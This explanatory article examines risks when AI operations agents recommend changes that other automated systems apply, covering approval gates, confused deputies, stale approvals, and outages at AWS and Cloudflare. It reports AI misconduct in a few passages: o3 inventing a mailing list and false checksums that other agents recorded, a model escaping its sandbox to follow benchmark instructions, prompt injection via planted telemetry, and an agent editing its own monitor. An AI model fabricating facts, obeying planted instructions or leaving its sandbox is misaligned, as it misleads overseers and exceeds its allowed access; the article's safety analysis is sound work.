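# AI systems recommending changes to other AI systems: the risks of chained automated decisions in operations

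## What does it mean for one AI system to recommend a change to another?

Operations is the work of keeping a technical service running, which includes monitoring it, diagnosing and repairing faults, and adjusting capacity as demand changes. Companies that run computer networks, cloud platforms and large websites automated parts of this work long ago. They now give some of it to agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that plan, use tools and act in repeated steps. One agent may diagnose a problem and produce a recommendation, an output that proposes a change without making it. A second automated system then makes the change, sometimes before any person has looked at it.

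A chain is a sequence of automated decisions in which each decision after the first uses an earlier one as input. A handoff is the point where one system's output becomes another's input. A chain can repair a fault in minutes while the engineers are asleep, but it can also act on a mistaken diagnosis in a live service, where other automated systems react to the result.

### The operations loop

Operations work is a loop of monitoring, diagnosis, recommendation, change and checking. Monitoring software collects metrics, logs and traces, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) define in a survey of research on language models in IT operations. Metrics are measurements such as memory use or network delay, logs are records of events such as error messages, and traces follow a single request through the services that handle it. When the data look wrong, the software raises an alert. Diagnosis is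 the search for the cause. A recommendation then proposes a remediation, which is a change that would repair the fault, such as a restart, a new setting, or a rollback to an earlier state known to work. A person or an automated system makes the change, and a check follows to see whether the fault has gone.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, its operations agent, illustrates the loop with an alert at 3:47 a.m. A web service's memory use has climbed for about two hours and reached 94%. The agent finds no recent deployment, retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and recommends a restart. An engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%. This is a weak check because a restart clears memory regardless of what filled it, so the lower reading shows that the symptom is gone but does not identify the cause.

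If the check fails, the loop starts again on a service that the first attempt has already changed. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes an agent called AI Operator that waits for a set period after each repair. If the alert persists, the agent starts a new investigation and looks for a different fix.

### Scripts, detectors and agents

The simplest automation in this loop is a fixed script, which runs the same commands whenever a given condition holds. An engineer can read it and know everything it may do. A statistical detector learns from past data what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures with a score or an alarm, but it changes nothing itself. Zhang and colleagues list the limits of the machine-learning tools used in this field before language models. Each model did one task, engineers had to prepare its input by hand, and performance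 dropped significantly after even minor changes to the software it monitored. Work on automatic repair mostly went no further than sorting incidents or suggesting a solution.

An agent built on a language model reads logs, tickets and source code as text, chooses each query based on the last answer, and can write and run commands. Microsoft promotes this as an advantage over scripts, because the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. This flexibility also means that engineers cannot list all the possible outcomes in advance. Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except for blocked categories such as deletions, so in practice its permissions limit the damage a wrong diagnosis can do.

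### A slow database

An online shop might use five automated systems to manage its order database. A monitoring model reports that a typical query now takes 400 milliseconds, up from 40 yesterday. A diagnosing agent reads the metrics and logs and concludes that the cache, which keeps recently used data in memory so the database doesn't have to fetch it from disk, is too small. It recommends raising the cache limit from 8 to 24 gigabytes, and a deployment agent writes the new limit into the configuration and applies it. The database now uses more memory, so a capacity agent, which keeps machines from running short of resources, moves it to a larger machine. A cost agent then finds that this machine is expensive and has idle processors, so it recommends a smaller one, which may not have room for a 24-gigabyte cache.

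The diagnosis may be correct, or that morning's release may have added a query that reads the whole order table every time, in which case the larger cache only masks the fault until the table outgrows it. The recommendation looks the same to the deployment agent in both cases. The capacity agent and the cost agent receive no recommendation from the diagnosing agent. They react to the state of the service, which they see through a memory reading and a bill, and neither has any record of why the cache grew.

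AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a walkthrough that closely matches the first half of this story. It connects two AWS agents, using a sample application. When an alarm fires, AWS DevOps Agent investigates and writes a mitigation plan. A small program extracts the plan's summary and step-by-step instructions and puts them in a queue, and a second program turns them into a prompt. Kiro CLI, a coding agent running with nobody at the terminal, then edits the application's code or infrastructure template and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that awaits approval. Automated checks limit which files it may change and how many. The only human step is a developer's approval of the pull request, after which a pipeline deploys the change.

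When one agent hands another a plan and its stated reasons, but not the metrics and logs behind the plan, the second agent has little evidence to test the diagnosis with.

Chains can also include products from different companies. Dynatrace, a monitoring vendor, describes a setup in which its product's findings about a software vulnerability go to Azure SRE Agent, which gathers further details and assigns the repair to GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. The second half of the shop's story is less well documented. Google is adopting a protocol that lets agents specialised in monitoring, rollouts or capacity work together, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues name feedback loops among the dangers of automation, but they report no case in which one agent's repair set off another agent.

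### From advice to unapproved action

How much harm a wrong recommendation can do depends on the authority of whatever receives it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass. One such gate is a review gate, where a person or a separate check must approve a change before it takes effect. On this definition, an agent gains autonomy when an operator removes a gate or gives it a tool that makes changes, not when its model becomes more capable.

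Google's reliability engineers use a ladder of five levels.

| Level | What automation does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Monitors | Investigates, decides and makes the change |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Approves and makes the change |
| L2, partial | Also makes the change, after approval | Approves each plan |
| L3, high | Also approves, in well-defined cases | Handles novel situations |
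| L4, full | Plans several steps, watches the results and changes course | No required step |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents, which it can repair without an engineer's approval. It doesn't act on the service directly at either level. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a separate actuation agent, Actus, that receives the request, does a dry run, and confirms that the request targets an open incident and that no conflicting action is under way. If the risk looks high, Actus downgrades an L3 request to L2 and sends it to a person. The researchers describe these safety boundaries as deterministic, so the recommendation passes from a language model to something much closer to a fixed script.

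Microsoft lets customers choose between two modes for Azure SRE Agent. In review mode, the agent proposes a change to cloud resources and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but advises customers to switch a trigger to autonomous mode once they have consistently approved the agent's proposals for two to four weeks.

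AWS's DevOps Agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, and each change needs an operator's approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature on two staged faults. In the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and wrote a plan but could not carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include the necessary operation. In the second, the network lacked a route. The agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the application. The first test shows that an agent can recommend changes it cannot make. If a second system with broader permissions had picked up the plan, the first agent's limit would not have prevented the change.

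### What gets changed

Most changes fall into four groups: settings, capacity, access rights and code. Settings include the shop's cache limit and Takayama's network route. Capacity covers the size and number of machines and the traffic they receive. For example, Google's agents can "drain" a cluster, which means steering requests away from it. Access rights determine who and what may reach a resource. Microsoft says its agent can create role assignments if the agent's own permissions allow it. Code is the broadest group, since a coding agent can alter anything the program does.

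These changes differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An operator can restore a cache limit to its old value in one step. Reversing a software release is harder when dozens of changes have followed it because, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out, the rollback may also remove security patches added since.

An AI agent may recommend changes to another agent, such as new instructions, a new alert threshold, different permissions, another model version, or a change to the monitor that watches it. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes an alert about the prompt cache of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. This cache lets a language model skip reprocessing the opening of a prompt when it matches an earlier one. The team asked the agent to investigate the alert.

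The operations agent found that calls to one model averaged about 180 tokens (word fragments), far below the 4,096 at which caching starts, so they could never have used the cache and their alerts were false alarms. For a second model, the share of cached tokens had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week, and the agent traced the drop to a single code change that had reordered the prompts. It submitted one fix to the prompt pipeline, which supplies its own instructions, and another to its own monitor, removing the uncacheable calls from the alert.

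At Google, a language model judges AI Operator's work by comparing it with repairs that human experts have verified. After one wrong diagnosis, the judge wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan to improve AI Operator. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say who then carries out such a plan. Actus also changes permissions automatically, at least to restrict them, whenever it lowers the autonomy of a request. AWS prevents its agent from expanding its own permissions. According to the documentation Takayama quotes, the agent will not alter permission boundaries, even with an operator's approval, because those boundaries constrain the agent itself.

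The effects of a change to an AI system are harder to predict than those of a new cache limit. An operator can look up what a cache limit does in the database manual, but no manual explains how a reworded instruction will alter an agent's conclusions across thousands of future incidents. The effect may show only in the few incidents where the wording changes the decision. Azure SRE Agent also keeps notes that later sessions read, so a mistaken note can mislead an investigation long after it was written. sanchitmehta calls the problem of outdated notes unsolved. The reordered prompts were an easier case because a counter recorded the damage and one code change explained it, whereas no such counter would record a decline in an agent's judgement.

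Changes to a monitor are also hard to check because they alter the evidence that the check relies on. Suppose the shop's diagnosing agent had recommended a higher threshold for the monitoring model, so that 400 milliseconds no longer counted as slow. The alert would clear and the check would pass, but customers would wait as long as before. Microsoft's agent had good reasons for narrowing its alert, but passing the check after such a change cannot show whether the reasons were good.

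### Use in late 2026

Agents that investigate and recommend are in ordinary commercial use. According to AWS, its DevOps Agent entered preview on 2 December 2025 and became generally available on 31 March 2026. Microsoft reports more than 1,300 Azure SRE Agents deployed internally and 35,000 incidents mitigated, but that total does not separate the repairs people approved from those the agent made alone. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, also without a breakdown by level of autonomy.

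Newer products connect more agents to one another without always giving them more authority. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page lists announcements from the 2026 Ignite conference, including collaboration with other teams' agents and investigations that cover AWS and Google Cloud. A version for individual application developers, announced at the same event, is read-only and can only propose fixes. GeekWire reported that another Microsoft product, the Azure Copilot Observability Agent, helps engineers find a likely cause but does not repair it, while a feature called "autonomous operations" is in preview.

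In December 2026 the trade press began to describe agents as taking charge of incidents. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported on a NeuBird product in which an agent acts as incident commander, directing the response to an outage and calling in people when it needs their judgement. The article is based on an interview with NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, at an AWS conference for which the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner. Ramakrishnan said the agent could build and help roll out a security patch within seconds, but under customers' own "approvals and gates". The headline therefore describes a change in who coordinates the response more than an end to human approval. A day earlier Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, had written that most businesses still have a person review an agent's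 critical decisions before it acts.

The uses described in published research are more cautious still. Bilal and colleagues searched publications up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 systems that researchers or companies had tried out on operations tasks. Eight of them only read data and gave advice. The other five could draft changes or make limited ones, and four of those five made changes during evaluation, mostly in test environments. None demonstrated broad control of the whole loop with independent assurance, and no evaluation covered the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. Companies may have gone further in practice, since they describe some of their systems only in engineering reports or not at all. One such report is Google's account of AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents without approval.

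## How does a recommendation become an action that nobody reviewed?

Google's AI Operator repairs minor incidents without approval because engineers decided in advance that it could. Other changes skip review even though nobody decided that they should. An agent's approval step is usually part of its harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says the harness may provide approval checkpoints. The online shop's cache change, from 8 to 24 gigabytes, could get past such a checkpoint in several ways, most of which don't require a malfunction or an attacker.

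### Confidence thresholds

The shop's deployment agent might apply any recommendation with a confidence score above 0.9 and send the rest to an engineer. The diagnosing agent scores the cache change at 0.93, so the deployment agent raises the limit while the engineers are asleep. Nobody reviewed this change, although a person chose the 0.9 threshold, perhaps months earlier and with other changes in mind.

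If the scores are well calibrated, about 20 of 200 recommendations scored at 0.9 will be wrong. Language models will make more mistakes than that if they overstate their confidence, and Reid and colleagues list frequently misstated confidence among the models' known weaknesses. The score may also cover only the diagnosis. The agent could be right that the cache is too small and still have no estimate of whether the machine has 16 gigabytes to spare.

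Google runs the cooling plant in some of its data centres with an AI that uses neural networks to predict energy use. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) write that the AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. This is stricter than the shop's arrangement, because the score concerns the action and even a high-scoring action must satisfy limits that the plant's operators have set.

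### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets a whole class of changes through without individual review. Suppose the shop's engineers have approved six cache increases in a month, all of them sound, and now tell the deployment agent to apply further increases without asking. The seventh is prompted by a different fault, a new query that reads the whole order table. The agent can still apply it without asking, because the engineers defined the approved class by the setting that changes, not by the fault behind the change. Microsoft's advice to automate whatever a customer has consistently approved for two to four weeks has the same weakness, since the customer's approvals cover only the faults that occurred in that period.

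A customer can also give standing approval by leaving a default setting unchanged. An older version of Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent listed review mode as the default for incident response plans and described a global setting that capped every plan's autonomy. The current version lists autonomous mode as the default, although Microsoft still recommends review mode for production incidents. Elsewhere Microsoft says that in autonomous mode "pre-approved sub-agents execute actions automatically". In that description, the approval applies to an agent, so it covers whatever the agent later decides to do within its permissions.

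Review mode asks for approval only before changes to Azure infrastructure. According to Microsoft, the agent can send an email or post to a Teams channel without approval, based on its own reasoning and its plan's instructions, unless the customer adds further controls. In a chain of agents, that message may pass a recommendation to the next agent. If the shop's deployment agent watches the channel, a post saying that the cache needs 24 gigabytes can start the change.

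### The confused deputy

The diagnosing agent in the shop can read metrics and logs but cannot write to the configuration. The deployment agent can write to the configuration of every service. If the deployment agent checks only whether it has permission to make a change, it will apply whatever the diagnosing agent proposes, so the diagnosing agent in effect gains write access.

Security engineers call the deployment agent in this position a confused deputy. In the usual case, as David C describes it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, an attacker with few privileges gets a privileged component to make a request for them. The shop has no attacker, but the mechanism is the same. Bilal and colleagues separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it, but this protects the service only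 if the executing system also checks what the requester is entitled to ask for.

Some experimental evidence suggests that authority widens in this way without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Xu and colleagues in which a supervising agent delegates tasks to subagents, with every component working as intended. Across 90,000 traced runs, the permissions belonging to one user request expanded at each handoff, and the rate of unauthorised actions rose nonlinearly with the number of layers. These were test runs rather than live services, so they show that the effect exists but give little indication of how often it causes damage in operations.

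Sometimes an agent borrows a person's permissions. According to Microsoft, when Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission it needs, it asks for temporary access to act on a user's behalf. A person is still involved, but the user is lending the agent authority that nobody had given it. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* reports that Amazon blamed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro on an engineer's use of a role with overly broad permissions.

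### Notes that become facts

The diagnosing agent might not send its recommendation to anyone and instead close a ticket with the line "Order database slow, cache too small". A week later, another agent searches old tickets for similar symptoms, finds the line and recommends a larger cache, treating the first agent's untested guess as a precedent. The ticket needed no approval because writing it changed nothing in the service.

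Old documents can have the same effect. Amazon attributes one incident on its retail site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting about them. Whether or not AI contributed to the wider pattern, a person acted on the advice in the wiki case. A deployment agent in the engineer's place would have changed the live site based on the outdated page without anyone reading the advice.

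An agent's own memory is a less visible store of this kind. Agents that work for long periods summarise their notes to save space, and each summary may drop the reasons for a conclusion. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents often catch their mistakes within a session by going back to their action logs. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given.

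Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the term "authority collapse" for a related loss, in which the stored note keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on it. They cite tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In the shop, "the cache may be too small, but check for new queries first" would become "the cache is too small". They also cite work in which agents whose memory added entries but never revoked any did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

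The best-known case of invented information spreading among AI agents comes from the AI Village project, which in spring 2025 gave a group of agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. The agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

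All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the project's help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by a language model and labelled as possibly inaccurate, adds that o3 reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there. It also quotes a message from an organiser, Adam, about sign-up responses that the agents thought they had lost. Adam suspected that one agent had hallucinated the data "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

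The empty file mattered because it left a trace of the invented list that a search could find. Once every agent had recorded the list, an agent that checked with the others would have found that they agreed, even though all their records went back to one source. Accuracy had little to do with what spread, and the other agents ignored a real piece of artwork that Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed to all of them. AI Village suspects that the mix of models caused the trouble, because o3 invented a good deal and the others tended to take things at face value and save them. Those models are now well behind the best ones, and the mistake wasted a few days of effort. But an operations agent can likewise store an invention in a ticket system, where others will look for facts, and some of those others can change a live service.

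### Stale approvals

An approval is stale if the conditions under which a person gave it no longer hold when the change is made. At 2 a.m., an engineer at the shop approves the 24-gigabyte cache for a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. The change waits in a queue behind a software release. At 4 a.m., the cost agent moves the database to a machine with 16 gigabytes, and at 5 a.m., the deployment agent finds a valid approval and applies the new limit. The change is logged as reviewed, although nobody considered a 24-gigabyte cache on a 16-gigabyte machine. Automated checks can also go stale, as one did in AWS's October 2025 outage, which involved conventional automation.

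The risk grows with the delay and the number of other systems that can alter the service in the meantime. A retry can add to the risk if the deployment agent uses one approval for two changes. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record each approval and how many times an agent has acted on it. They cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An investigator could not tell from such logs whether an approval came before or after the machine changed.

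An action can also go unreviewed because a scheduled task keeps an old setting. When an ordinary user creates a scheduled task for Azure SRE Agent through its API, the task cannot have more autonomy than the agent's global mode allows. Microsoft says this limit applies only at creation, and later runs keep the task's configured mode. A task set to run autonomously while the global mode allowed it would therefore keep acting without approval after an administrator switched the agent to review mode.

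In other cases the approval is still valid, but the agent has lost the conditions attached to it. The engineer may have approved the larger cache only outside trading hours, and an agent that remembers the approval but not this condition will raise the limit at midday. Conditions can be lost when an agent's working text grows too long and its harness condenses the earlier part. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this step kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. OpenAI found that its own models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and reports that training for this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

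### Why language models act on what they read

A fixed script usually stops with an error when it receives an unexpected sentence, but a language model may do what the sentence says. David C explains the difference by comparing a model with a database. Programmers can send a database its command and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A model receives everything, including an engineer's order, a line in a log and another agent's plan, as one stream of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers train models to give some parts of the stream priority, but David C argues that this training imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that the problem may never be completely fixed.

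*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than as commands. When Claude directs subagents, it should treat what they send back the same way. Its own messages to them do carry authority, because it counts as their operator or user.

The effect of a recommendation therefore depends partly on where a chain's designers place it. In AWS's walkthrough, the coding agent receives the mitigation plan as a prompt, where a user's request would normally go, so it is following its design when it carries the plan out. If the same plan arrived as an attached file with a request to assess it, the guidance would call for more scepticism. Recommendations also tend to be imperatives, such as "raise the limit" or "restart the service", so they read like orders wherever they appear.

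Models do not reliably follow the intended rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark on which an agent using a leading model of the time followed instructions planted in its inputs in about a quarter of cases. A more recent example involved no malice. In an account by OpenAI quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the company told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

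How easily this kind of mistake can happen depends on the form of the handoff. In a free-text handoff, the deployment agent might receive the sentence "The order cache is undersized, so raise it to 24 GB, outside trading hours if possible." It must work out which cache this means, how binding "if possible" is, and whether the sentence is advice or an order. A structured handoff puts the same content into fixed fields, including the target machine, the old value, the new value, the requester, the approval number and an expiry time. An ordinary program can then refuse the change if the machine is no longer the same one, the approval has expired or the requester lacks permission to ask for it. These checks would have stopped both the stale approval and the confused deputy.

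Structured fields would not have caught a wrong diagnosis, since "cache too small" fits in a field whether or not it is true. A form can also hide doubt, because a caveat that would fit in a paragraph, such as "I could not rule out the new query", is lost if the form has no field for it. Shah and Kathrotia tested structured records of each transfer in 240 multi-step runs with deliberately introduced faults. The records located root causes and revealed violations that ordinary logs of tool calls missed. Most of the other studies they draw on concern coding agents and text-based tools, so it is still uncertain how well such records would work across several companies' operations agents.

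### Planted telemetry

An attacker can exploit an operations agent through the data it uses for diagnosis. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that planting false monitoring data can mislead agents into repairs that compromise the systems they manage. The attack ran automatically and needed no prior knowledge of the target. The attacker did not need permission to change anything because the agent already had it, which makes the agent a confused deputy in the original sense.

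The experiments demonstrated a weakness in agents built on language models but did not document attacks on real companies. A review gate may not stop such an attack, because an engineer who checks a recommendation against the same monitoring data may find that the data support it. Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that cleans the data before the agent reads them. In their tests, it reliably blocked these attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance.

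### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Review can also disappear because the people who do it want to stop. Google's cooling system is a well-documented case from before agents were built on language models. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended ways to save energy, and data centre operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned from the system, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment worked better. But they found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

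By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and chooses the best combination that satisfies its safety constraints. A separate control system on site checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can take over at any time, in which case conventional rules run the plant. The five-minute cycle produces 288 rounds of decisions a day, far more than people who already found the advice burdensome could have reviewed.

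So the operators moved from judging actions to setting limits and watching for trouble. No one reviews an unusual action that stays within those limits. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the system use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. The system would also have carried out an unusual action with a bad effect without review, as long as it broke no constraint.

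The company reports that savings in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. That figure does not measure how many poor actions the operators would have rejected. Cooling also suits this arrangement better than most operations work, because engineers can set a safe temperature as a number. The shop's engineers could likewise cap the size of the cache, but they could not tell from the cap whether the cache was slowing the database. Google began with a narrow range of permitted actions, giving up some savings for safety, and Gamble and Gao planned to widen it as the technology matured.

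## What has gone wrong in real operations?

The most detailed public accounts of automated changes going wrong concern conventional automation, in which one fixed program makes a decision and another carries it out. AWS and Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, both published long post-mortems of their outages in late 2025, in which they gave times and causes and admitted fault. The public has learned about incidents involving AI agents mostly from leaks, news reports and one customer's angry post, and the companies often dispute the cause.

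### AWS, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers of AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until 2:20 p.m. the next day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began with the programs that maintain DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a service's name into its machines' numerical addresses.

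A program called the planner monitors the health and capacity of DynamoDB's load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers. It regularly writes a plan of which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three other programs, called enactors, pick up the latest plan and apply it to each of the service's endpoints in turn. Endpoints are the names through which customers connect. The enactors run independently in separate zones, so updates continue if one zone fails. No person reviews the planner's recommendations before the enactors apply them.

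An enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one enactor passed this check and then ran unusually slowly because it kept retrying several endpoints. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every endpoint. The slow enactor then reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. At the same time, the fast enactor was running a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the slow enactor's plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the endpoint.

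Customers and AWS's own services could no longer connect to DynamoDB by that name. The missing plan also prevented every enactor from applying a new one, so the automation could not repair the damage and engineers had to step in. They identified the DNS records as the problem 50 minutes after the first failures and had restored all of them by 2:25 a.m.

Each step had a sensible purpose. The check was accurate when the enactor made it, and deleting old plans is harmless if nothing is using them. Both steps relied on enactors applying plans quickly, which they normally do. The new plans were correct, so a more intelligent planner would not have prevented the outage.

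Most of the disruption came after engineers had repaired this fault. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program to manage its physical servers. The program holds a lease, or time-limited claim, on each server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. Those checks need DynamoDB, so they failed during the database outage and the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

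When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but it had so many to renew that they timed out before it could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the overload continued even after the original DNS error was fixed. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the program had leases on every server again.

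A safeguard caused the next failure. New virtual machines were starting again, but the program that sends their network settings had its own backlog, so some ran for a while without a working connection. AWS's Network Load Balancer service has a health checker that tests machines and removes any that fail. It put the new machines into service before their settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed its tests. The results alternated between failing and healthy, and the checker kept removing machines and bringing them back. This extra work slowed the checker, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a zone that appears to be in trouble. Failover took still more healthy capacity out of service.

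Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, and the healthy machines returned to service. Removing a machine that fails its test works well when one machine has broken. But if the test itself is faulty, the system removes good machines and leaves the rest with more traffic than they can handle.

Other automated repairs ran into the same shortage. Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, replaces the machines in a customer's cluster when their credentials expire. EC2 could not supply replacements, so the clusters got stuck halfway through the repair and could not answer queries. AWS did not finish restoring these clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

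AWS's support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond successfully. The system did respond, but with invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

A month later, an automatically distributed file took down much of Cloudflare's network. One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers write rules that block or admit traffic based on the score. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make predictions. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes and the system sends it straight to the whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

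At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database to make access more secure. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to read, so it began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates took it past 200, the most that the traffic software had reserved memory for. The software could have rejected the file and kept the previous one, but it crashed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages.

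Outside measurements match this account. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports in *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) that a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watches returned errors within minutes. It lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but engineers took about two more hours to trace it to the file. They had updated only part of the database, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a good or bad file depending on which part it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, making an attack seem even more likely. Engineers stopped distributing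 new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. An operations agent that tried a repair just before a good file arrived would have seen the errors stop and could have wrongly recorded the repair as a success.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one when both versions failed. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' rules against bots would have turned away many real visitors. Customers on the old version had no error page indicating that the scores were meaningless.

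The second failure involved a chain in which a machine-learning model's output went directly to rules that acted on it, with no person in between. The cause was broken input, not a poor prediction by the model. Because the input came from inside the company, the software did not check it as strictly as input from users. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files just as strictly.

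### The Flash Crash of 2010

In an older case, from financial markets, automated programs reacted to one another's activity without exchanging recommendations. US markets fell steeply and then recovered on 6 May 2010, in what is known as the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated it, and the CFTC's page for the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their findings to 30 September.

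According to the report's findings, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to protect a portfolio of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on a share index. The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post about the report, points out that this created a loop, because selling raised the trading volume and higher volume made the program sell faster.

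The program's own sales were too small to drive that loop. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. Its sales lift the volume to 10,900, and in the next minute it sells 981, but the figure soon levels off just below 990. The selling keeps accelerating only if other traders respond to each sale with many trades of their own. High-frequency trading programs did this by passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators' report called a "hot potato" effect. The selling program used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, although much of that volume came from programs that were not designed to hold what they bought.

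During the flash crash, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In about 20 minutes, more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but FOW adds that many other trades at badly depressed prices stood.

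Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Crash Cart* that the selling program was one cause among several. Economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the program started to sell contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other venues within minutes.

### Advice that people followed

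In two incidents reported in March 2026, a person acted on bad advice from an AI. In one, at Amazon's retail site, an engineer relied on what an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. The site had several outages within about a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents, one of which kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The article also describes a note to staff, obtained by CNBC, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure. Treadwell acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

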